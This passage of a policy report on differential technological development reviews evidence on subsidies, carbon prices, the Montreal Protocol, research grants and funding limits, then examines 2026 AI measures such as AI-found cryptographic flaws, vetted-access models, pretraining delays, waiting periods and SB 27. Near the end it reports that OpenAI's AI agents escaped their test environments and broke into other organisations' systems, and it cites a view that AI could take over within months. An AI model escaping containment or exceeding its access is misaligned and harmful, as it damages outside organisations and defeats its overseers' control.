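It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the subsidies, because shipments grew fairly steadily. A price that falls with every doubling of shipments therefore looks almost the same as one that falls every year because of research elsewhere. Suppose a substitute costs ten times as much as the technology it should replace, and its shipments double every three years. If its price falls 20 percent per doubling, it matches the other technology's price in about 31 years. A subsidy that shortens the doubling time to two years cuts this to 21. But if half of the fall in price would have come with time anyway, the same subsidy saves about six years instead of ten. Sandberg adds that survivorship bias can contribute to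 such curves, since people mostly plot the prices of technologies that succeeded.

He also describes two patterns of progress. Some technologies need heavy investment before they take off, then improve exponentially until they approach their limits. Research more often yields the most at the start, when investigators know little. A modest grant may therefore achieve a lot in a neglected field of safety research, while a substitute that has to compete on price may need decades of support.

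A cheap substitute does not by itself end the use of a risky technology. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024 because energy demand grew by more than clean sources could supply.

### Making the risky technology more expensive

Governments can also push inventors towards a substitute by raising the cost of the technology it replaces. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues measured this effect in the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005 and counted inventions important enough for their owners to patent them in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

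Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and a carmaker that expects to sell mostly in Germany will care most about German prices. The researchers inferred which markets mattered to each firm from where it had patented before 1986. When the fuel price in a firm's markets was 10 percent higher, the firm filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The ratio of clean to dirty patents rose by about 16 percent, which is the kind of relative change Bostrom advocates.

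Firms also tended to continue with the technology they already knew, which slows any change of direction. A firm with a 10 percent larger stock of clean patents filed about 3 percent more new ones, and the effect was nearly twice as strong for dirty patents. In 2005 firms were filing about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. On the study's main estimates, a 40 percent rise in fuel prices would make the two numbers roughly equal. But in the study's simulation of that rise, accumulated clean knowledge took 15 years to overtake accumulated dirty knowledge. With a 10 percent rise, it took until after 2030.

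The effect on clean patents is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers used fuel taxes instead of full prices, a 10 percent increase was associated with only 4 percent more clean patents and 2 percent fewer dirty ones. Of the three statistical methods they tried, two showed a clear increase in clean patents in the main data, but only one still did when the analysis started in 1991.

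Research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with slightly more patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines, the area that received most of the money. This matters for safety technology because making a risky technology less harmful can also make it more attractive. More efficient petrol cars pollute less per mile, but they are cheaper to run, so people may buy more of them and drive further.

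A binding rule can have the same effect as a higher price. Chemical manufacturers began looking for substitutes for ozone-destroying CFCs in the late 1970s, but stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much, and regulation no longer seemed likely. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group was 28 industrial pollutants that were unrelated to ozone but had followed a similar trend before the Montreal Protocol. Relative to these pollutants, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent and articles by more than 500 percent. The increase became clear two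 to three years after the treaty.

A second method gave much smaller increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. This method counted each patent only once, even if the patent mentioned several of the substitutes, as about 40 percent did, so the lower figures are probably safer. By one estimate, just limiting CFC production to its 1980 level would have raised prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. Chemical companies therefore responded much less than carmakers did to each percentage point of price increase.

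Dugoua found that patenting of the substitutes rose gradually. If industry had already had them and was waiting to reveal them, as some accounts of the treaty hold, companies would have rushed to patent them in 1988. Consumer pressure does not explain the rise, since patents rose about as much for molecules that consumers never encountered. But the estimates also include the effect of stricter amendments in 1990 and 1992, and a mention in a patent is only a rough measure of progress.

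The Montreal Protocol redirected research towards substitutes for CFCs without any known programme of research grants. Companies expected governments to enforce the treaty because it restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which made it hard for anyone to profit by continuing to make CFCs elsewhere. Research then made further cuts cheaper, and by 1992 governments had agreed to a complete ban. This suggests that a government does not have to choose the final strength of a differential technological development policy at the start, because a modest but binding limit can make the substitute cheaper and stricter limits easier to adopt later.

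Some of the new molecules, the hydrofluorocarbons, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty again in 2016 to phase them down.

### Paying scientists to change subject

Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, found that getting academics to change their research topics even slightly costs a great deal, whereas Sandberg expected them to follow money readily. Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied competitions in which the NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

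Myers compared NIH grant applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then used scientists' choices of which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it takes to redirect their research. The further a scientist's earlier work was from a competition's topic, the more they had to change. To change 30 percent of their work, a common amount in the data, a scientist would have to expect about $4 million, much more than a typical NIH grant. At that rate, moving a thousand scientists 30 percent of the way towards a protective field would cost $4 billion, and many of them might drift back within five years.

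The money pays for research as well as compensating scientists for the trouble of changing direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. The estimates come from established biomedical researchers, who have spent years specialising. Students who have not yet chosen a field would probably be cheaper to attract, although these studies did not measure that.

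If Myers is right, supporters of DTD should expect a short burst of funding to have little lasting effect on what scientists study. They might do better to pay for retraining. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change their laboratory's focus, without also requiring them to produce papers.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The development of Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest acceleration of a defensive technology in recent history, relied on people who did not have to change fields. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The American company Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer in mid-March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

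Much of the research behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine predated the virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that it provoked less inflammation. Other researchers had spent years developing fatty particles that could deliver it into cells. Scientists studying the related virus that causes MERS had worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to learn. Moderna and its partners at the NIH could therefore design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genome.

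Testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, and governments could speed up both by spending money. The United States alone committed more than $10 billion. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could build up production during the trials and overlap stages they would normally run one after another.

Eleven months was still slow for a pandemic, and by early December the official death count had reached about 1.5 million. A faster-spreading or deadlier virus would have left less time. Designing the vaccine was already quick, so Buterin's goal of a vaccine within a month of an outbreak would require much shorter trials and factories that were ready beforehand.

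Emergency money is therefore most useful when someone has already funded years of research that had no obvious customer. The billions spent in 2020 would have achieved far less without the fifteen years of research that came before.

### Withholding money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists obtained the cells by destroying embryos. They could still use federal grants to study cell lines that already existed, but not new ones. The restriction lasted until March 2009.

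The restriction applied to federal funding, so privately funded research remained legal. But a researcher who used both private and federal money had to run physically separate laboratories.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. They compared these with papers that built on early work in RNA interference, a gene-silencing method discovered at about the same time but unaffected by the 2001 limits on federal stem-cell funding. American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level. Most of the decline came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered, mainly because of scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

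If American output was 37 percent below expectations for three years, American laboratories lost about 13 months of work. The United States produced about a third of the world's papers on the subject, so the worldwide loss was at most four or five months of work, and less if other countries did more to compensate.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) looked at a longer period in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a ten-year total can hide a dip followed by a recovery. Funding from American states also matters. Vakili and colleagues put it at $250 million in 2007, although Furman and colleagues noted that by then researchers had received only a limited part of the money states had approved. Research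 became concentrated in the states that paid for it, above all California.

Vakili and colleagues also compared the United States with ten countries where laws or strong social norms constrained the research itself, and with 34 more permissive countries. The table shows each group's share of the world's papers. A paper with authors in several countries counts for each of them.

| Country or group | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
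|---|---|---|---|
| United States, funding limits | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries' share of embryonic stem-cell papers was less than half of what one would expect from their share of papers in the other two fields. The American share shows no such gap. So restricting the research itself seems to have had a much larger and more lasting effect than withholding some of the money. But the restrictions may not explain the whole gap, because a public that dislikes a field may both restrict it and produce fewer scientists who want to enter it. And since the figures are shares, they don't show whether the world as a whole did less of this research.

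Some of the work clearly moved abroad. Almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. American scientists in this field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Scientists in China, India and Brazil also told an interviewer that reluctance in countries such as the United States had given them an opportunity. The creation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted most directly, fell by only about 6 percent relative to the rest of American research on these cells.

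The American government's 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research relies mainly on control of federal grants, as its restrictions on stem-cell research did. It may work better, because few donors would pay to make a virus more transmissible, whereas patients and philanthropists were eager to pay for stem-cell research.

### Withholding knowledge

Secrecy seems to have had longer-lasting effects than the American limits on stem-cell funding. During the Second World War, the United States ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and it lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Sandberg, citing the economist Daniel Gross, reports that such orders appear to have kept technologies out of the public domain, and that they reduced later invention and commercial use even after the government lifted them.

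One likely reason for the difference is that stem-cell scientists knew what they were missing and could look for another funder, while engineers cannot build on an invention they have never heard of. Soviet censors let Ufimtsev publish, so American engineers could build on his work.

But secrecy has to begin before anyone publishes, so it depends heavily on foresight. It also hides useful inventions along with dangerous ones. Wartime secrecy covered fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and not all the later inventions it prevented would have been weapons. A DTD policy that classified research on dangerous pathogens could likewise slow vaccine researchers who need to read it.

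### Whether deterred research stops or moves

These studies leave open whether it is generally easier to attract research or to deter it. Grants attract scientists slowly and expensively, while withholding grants deters them quickly, though many find other funding. Prices and binding rules attract some research and deter other research at the same time, and their effects can grow as inventors build on earlier work.

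In the car study, a 10 percent increase in fuel prices had a larger percentage effect on clean patents than on dirty ones, but the clean field was much smaller. Every thousand firms filed an average of about 81 clean and 227 dirty patents a year, so the price increase would add about 8 clean patents and remove about 13 dirty ones. When a protective field is small, even a policy that works well in percentage terms may discourage more research than it encourages. This is a reason for governments to build up the protective field with funding first and restrict the risky technology later, if there is time.

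Whether restraint reduces risk also depends on where the deterred work goes. Let *D* be the annual risk from the research that a policy stops at home, *m* the share of it that moves elsewhere, and *r* how risky the new laboratories are compared with the old ones. The world's annual risk then falls by

$$D(1-mr)$$

If half of the research that a policy restricts moves to equally safe laboratories, the policy achieves half of its purpose. If those laboratories are twice as dangerous, the policy doesn't reduce the risk at all, and if they are three times as dangerous, it increases the risk. Embryonic stem-cell research is a worrying precedent because scientists found other funders and other countries to work in within a few years. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol reduces the share of work that moves by making it harder to profit from moving.

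### Applying the results to catastrophic risks

People could see or measure the harm in most of these cases. Scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica two years before the Montreal Protocol, and Covid-19 was already killing thousands of people a day when companies were testing vaccines. Supporters of DTD, however, often ask governments to pay for protection against something that has never happened, so spending before 2020 may be a better guide to what they can expect than the spending that followed.

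Success was also easy to measure. In Pfizer's main trial of about 43,000 volunteers, 170 fell ill with Covid-19, only eight of whom had received the vaccine. Researchers could learn this within months because the virus was already widespread. Nobody can run such a trial against a pathogen that does not exist yet, so a funder might spend billions on broad vaccines and still not know how well they would work against an engineered one.

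Solar panels, electric cars and refrigerants also had paying customers, so once a subsidy or a rule had started the market, companies had a commercial reason to continue. Far-UVC lamps might attract customers too, but protective suits for an extreme pandemic have almost no commercial market, so governments would have to fund a stockpile indefinitely.

Rivalry is probably the largest difference between controlling CFCs and controlling weapons. A country that kept using CFCs would have saved some money on refrigerators, and trade restrictions could cancel that saving. A government that secretly developed a decisive weapon might gain far more, and it would not need to export the weapon to benefit. Trade penalties strong enough to protect the ozone layer might therefore do little to stop such a government, even if other countries found out in time to impose them.

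## Current policies that favour defence or slow the hazard

Governments and companies already apply versions of DTD, usually without using the name. Their choices are evidence of how much they will spend or give up for safety when they also have to consider voters, customers and rivals. In cryptography, for example, governments began funding a defence years before anyone could build the weapon it protects against.

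### Codes that a quantum computer cannot break

In August 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published its first three standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which were still far too small to break the encryption in use. Most secure internet connections begin with public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if others are listening. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on an ordinary computer, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve them, and NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016.

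An early start matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a sum. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the old codes, and *z* the years until somebody can break them. People have started too late if

$$x+y>z$$

Suppose hospitals must keep each record secret for 20 years, replacing their encryption will take 5 years, and the old encryption will be broken 15 years from now. A spy who copied a new file just before the switch could read it for the last 10 of its 20 years.

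Governments did little to make *z* longer. The United States restricted exports of quantum computers in 2024, but it and many other countries also funded research to build them. Government policy was almost entirely to speed up the defence, which officials call "migration".

The plan assumed that *z* depended on physicists building a quantum computer. But mathematicians have never proved that the problems behind public-key encryption are hard, so a clever enough method might solve them without one. Pimpale (September 2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might find such a method.

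There was already some evidence for this. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with one of its AI models. The first seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing documents that was meant to resist quantum computers. The second was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, and the company published both.

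The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers were already choosing new ones and would rather learn of flaws before installing them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography at once, since engineers would then have no safe public-key system to move to.

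### The disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. They do not affect NIST's new standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

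The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also moved up the deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the government's call for everyone to move faster.

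The companies said they ran the tests because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act", which is much the same reasoning as that behind DTD and defensive acceleration, though their announcement mentioned neither. Their openness in July and secrecy in December seem to follow the rule that researchers can publish an attack on a code that nobody uses yet, but should keep quiet about an attack on one that banks and hospitals still need.

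A second sum shows what the companies could influence. Let *w* be the year when defenders learn of a weakness, *m* the number of years they need to replace the code, and *a* the year when an attacker finds the same weakness. The code is open to attack for

$$w+m-a$$

years, if that number is above zero. If defenders learn of the weakness now, need three years to replace the code, and face an attacker who finds it in two, they are exposed for one year. Secrecy keeps *a* from falling, and faster migration reduces *m*. But the announcement may itself bring *a* forward, because codebreakers everywhere now know that there is something to find.

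The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. People familiar with the matter told the *New York Times* that the agency had made the request some weeks before the paper's story of 3 December, which is summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

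If the agency did make the request, it was asking for a stronger version of DTD than the companies had announced, because it wanted to delay a named line of research, although only at two companies. The secrecy would have prevented outsiders from judging whether the delay was worthwhile.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against any slowdown of research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), though she supported careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies. People trust a code because experts have tried for decades to break it. She wrote that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.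 Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement the next day.

In terms of the sum, Goldwasser's objection is that a pause raises *w* and leaves *a* unchanged. This objection is strong before anyone has found a weakness in a code. It is weaker afterwards, because the code's users already know they must replace it, and each improved attack is one more that a thief could steal. It still applies fully to research on the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some lattice-based codes, the family behind much post-quantum encryption. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, stressed that this result concerned the new generation of mathematical puzzles. Goldwasser judged that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical power, but engineers would certainly want to know about a more practical attack before they finished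 moving the internet to those codes. A narrow pause on research into attacks on the old codes could therefore make sense even if a general pause did not.

### Head starts for defenders

AI also finds flaws in ordinary software. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, describing "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

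AI companies try to use that window by giving their strongest tools to defenders first. When OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, it planned a broad release but initially limited the most powerful of those skills to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cyber security and biology. Organisations that work in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted users.

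This is a mild form of delay, in which the public waits for some capabilities and the companies decide who counts as a defender and how long the wait lasts. It also depends on good vetting, because a tool that helps owners find and repair flaws will also find those flaws for an attacker.

A head start is most useful to organisations that can act on it quickly. Suppose large companies repair half of their remaining flaws every month, while small hospitals and water companies take a year to repair half of theirs. After a three-month head start, the large companies have 12.5 percent of their flaws left and the small organisations have 84 percent. Attackers can then pick the easier targets. Publishing a repair may even make things worse for slow organisations, because attackers can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program.

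Defenders can reduce this inequality by repairing shared software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (free components that programmers build into other software). In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. A small hospital gains as much from a safer library as a bank does, if somebody installs the update. Such proofs used to require years of expert labour. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system. But a proof covers only the properties its author specified, sometimes only for inputs up to a certain size, and it does not stop an attacker who has stolen a password.

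The security company Irregular comes closest to using the language of DTD. In *The End-State Fallacy*, its chief executive, Lahav, calls for "Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration". Lahav accepts that AI may eventually check every line of code and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them. But Lahav thinks AI is currently increasing attackers' power faster than defenders', and that people who look forward to the safe end state can overlook the danger before it arrives.

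In biology, where fixing a weakness can take years, OpenAI has invested in young companies that work on defence. In November 2025 it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that designs countermeasures to biological threats that people might create with AI. The start-up calls its strategy "defensive co-scaling", meaning that spending on defences should grow along with spending on AI. This strategy amounts to DTD, and it is stronger than an ordinary grant because it would tie the budget for defence to the size of the hazard. However, OpenAI did not commit to such a link by investing.

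### How much Anthropic proposes to slow down

None of these measures targets the overall speed of AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that such measures were no longer enough. He wanted to improve AI's capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is close to Bostrom's description of DTD, but Amodei calls it pacing.

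In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models, submit them to outside tests and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The law would also let the government block dangerous models and keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

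The most specific restraint would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could extend the wait. AI already helps to write the software and run the experiments behind the next AI, and Amodei fears that models could eventually build their successors without human understanding.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had worked out how a law could enforce such a wait. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model, which would change if anyone altered the model. For a fixed number of days the developer may test that version for safety but not put it to work. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90 as faults became harder to find, and the auditor could grant an exception in an emergency. A fixed number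 of days is crude, but an auditor can count days more easily than measure safety.

Anthropic has adopted a milder version. As an experiment, it will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

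Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks, and thought this estimate slightly too low. The estimate is small because researchers keep inventing better methods while the big training run waits, and the run then benefits from them.

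The project's model gives larger figures for the waiting periods because a wait would apply repeatedly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
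|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland gave a single figure of about two months for the range from 60 to 90 days, and warned that all these medians are highly uncertain. The figures also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to much more capable models, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

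In September Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that each day of waiting produces 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, but only 2.1 when it is 60. Even if that ratio fell no further, a year's delay would require waiting about 174 days for each new model, roughly twice the top of Amodei's range. Their explanation is that researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

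The transfer of staff may therefore matter more than the postponement, because moving skilled people from the risky technology to the protective one slows the first and speeds up the second. But nobody has published an estimate of how much safer the transfer will make the next model. If each year of safety research reduces risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, 126 days would reduce it by about a third of a point and the six-week training delay by less than a hundredth. A hundred extra researchers could easily reduce risk by more than the training delay does.

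### Stronger proposals

Several people want much stronger policies. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only AI at least nine months old for AI research. On 8 December 2026 the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that combines a waiting period with a limit on the share of a developer's computing power used for frontier research. Both rules would begin on 1 April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support the bill.

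Gould and Bostock found that during a waiting period, a company can still run as many experiments as it likes with its older models. A cap on computing power closes this gap because the company has fewer machines to run them on. The cap also leaves computing power free for safety work and for serving customers, so it restricts research more than use. It is far milder than Buterin's standby pause.

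Paul Christiano, whose 2014 essay disputed the long-run value of faster progress, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A four-month delay would be a large part of that time, but it would still have to be long enough to finish the safety work. If that work takes years, the 90-day wait is far too short.

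Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the first belief without arguing for it. The choice between a waiting period and a pause depends heavily on this belief, since a few months are enough only if the remaining safety problems are nearly solved.

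### China and the American lead

The usual objection to slowing down is that China will catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, that delay would use up 29 to 83 percent of the lead. It might use up less, because some Chinese progress comes from copying American models and would slow down with them.

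Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has argued that this way of measuring the lead is misleading. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast. If *C* is the ratio of computing power and *S* the ratio of research speeds, these two figures fit

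$$S=C^{0.51}$$

An American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29 percent of its computing power. Using 57 percent would give it twice the Chinese laboratory's computing power and make it about 1.4 times as fast, leaving 43 percent for safety, security and customers. The American advantage in using AI would be larger still. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

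Parrack adds that developers who slow down to avoid accidents might progress just as fast overall. During 2026, OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its AI agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations.

The argument suits a cap on research computing better than a complete pause, since a laboratory that does no research gains nothing from having more chips. Parrack also raises objections to it. China might pool its computing power in one project, but if four American laboratories equally shared nine times as much, each would still have 2.25 times the Chinese total. Failure of export controls would be more serious, because the American lead depends on China's difficulty in getting chips. The lead could also disappear suddenly if spies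 stole a finished model, and Parrack doubts that the laboratories are on track to withstand a determined government. The risk of theft is a good reason for the six-week delay, which Anthropic says is mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

Competition with China is therefore a weak objection to a delay of two or three months, particularly if companies use the time to improve security, but a much stronger objection to a long pause in one country. Lifland accepts this and expects that a slowdown of many years would need an agreement with China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but does not slow AI development.

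A laboratory that delays may also be overtaken by a domestic rival. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined someone who thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor gets there first. If a delay gave the competitor a 10 percent chance of overtaking, Anthropic would have to raise its own system's chance of going well by about 2.2 percentage points to compensate. For that person, a short delay with productive safety work is worthwhile, but abandoning the race is not unless others stop too. A law that binds every American laboratory removes most of this risk, which is the best argument for moving from voluntary delays to legislation.

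### Whether the proposals serve Anthropic

Critics suspect that Anthropic would benefit from its own restraint. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sold them in November, eleven days before it announced the training delay.

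A waiting period for much more capable models most restricts the company with the best model and lets others catch up, although a law that froze every company in place would benefit the leader. SB 27 would also exempt small developers. Regulatory capture is a greater danger in the mandatory tests and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily, and in the choice of who decides that a model is safe enough. Amodei's support for outside evaluators, state laws and continued liability is some evidence against the charge, since all three expose Anthropic to pressure it does not control.

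Voluntary delays are harder to judge. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third commenter expected an employee to expose such a deception. An outside evaluator who could see how the company used its computers before and after November would settle the question more reliably.

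### Signs that a measure is working

The table shows where each measure falls on the range from weak to strong, how its backers describe it, and what result would count as success.

| Measure | Strength | Backers' term | Result that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-safe encryption | Speeds up protection, with a few export limits | Migration | Critical systems reject the old codes before anyone can break them |
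| Withholding the December methods | Two companies delay publication | Giving defenders time | Most users switch before anyone else finds or steals an attack |
| Reported NSA request | Delays one line of research at two companies | None; the agency disputes the reports | Adversaries make no similar discovery during the pause, and new codes still get thorough tests |
| Access for vetted users first | A short delay for the public | Trusted testers | Small organisations, as well as large ones, repair flaws before attackers use them |
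| Machine-checked software | Speeds up protection only | Formal verification | Serious flaws fall faster in verified libraries than in similar unverified ones |
| Irregular's strategy | Speeds up protection only | Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration | The time needed to repair a flaw falls below the time needed to exploit it |
| Investment in biodefence | Speeds up protection only | Defensive co-scaling | Teams produce a countermeasure quickly in a surprise drill with a harmless virus |
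| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | One company delays itself | Pacing | Outside evaluators find better security and alignment than in November |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Binds leading American developers | Waiting period | Testers find serious faults in time to keep them out of the next model |
| SB 27 | A waiting period plus a cap on research computing | Pacing | Frontier research slows while safety research does not |

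Anyone with the right software can check some of these results from outside. A server reveals which codes it accepts whenever another computer connects to it, so researchers will be able to see in July 2027 whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's public systems have switched on time. The pacing measures are much harder to test because, as with past bans, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Developers could still publish every serious fault they find during a wait, with the date and their response. If ten waits in a row turned up nothing, either the models would be safer than Amodei fears or the tests would be too weak to find the faults. Someone could tell which by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether the testers caught it.
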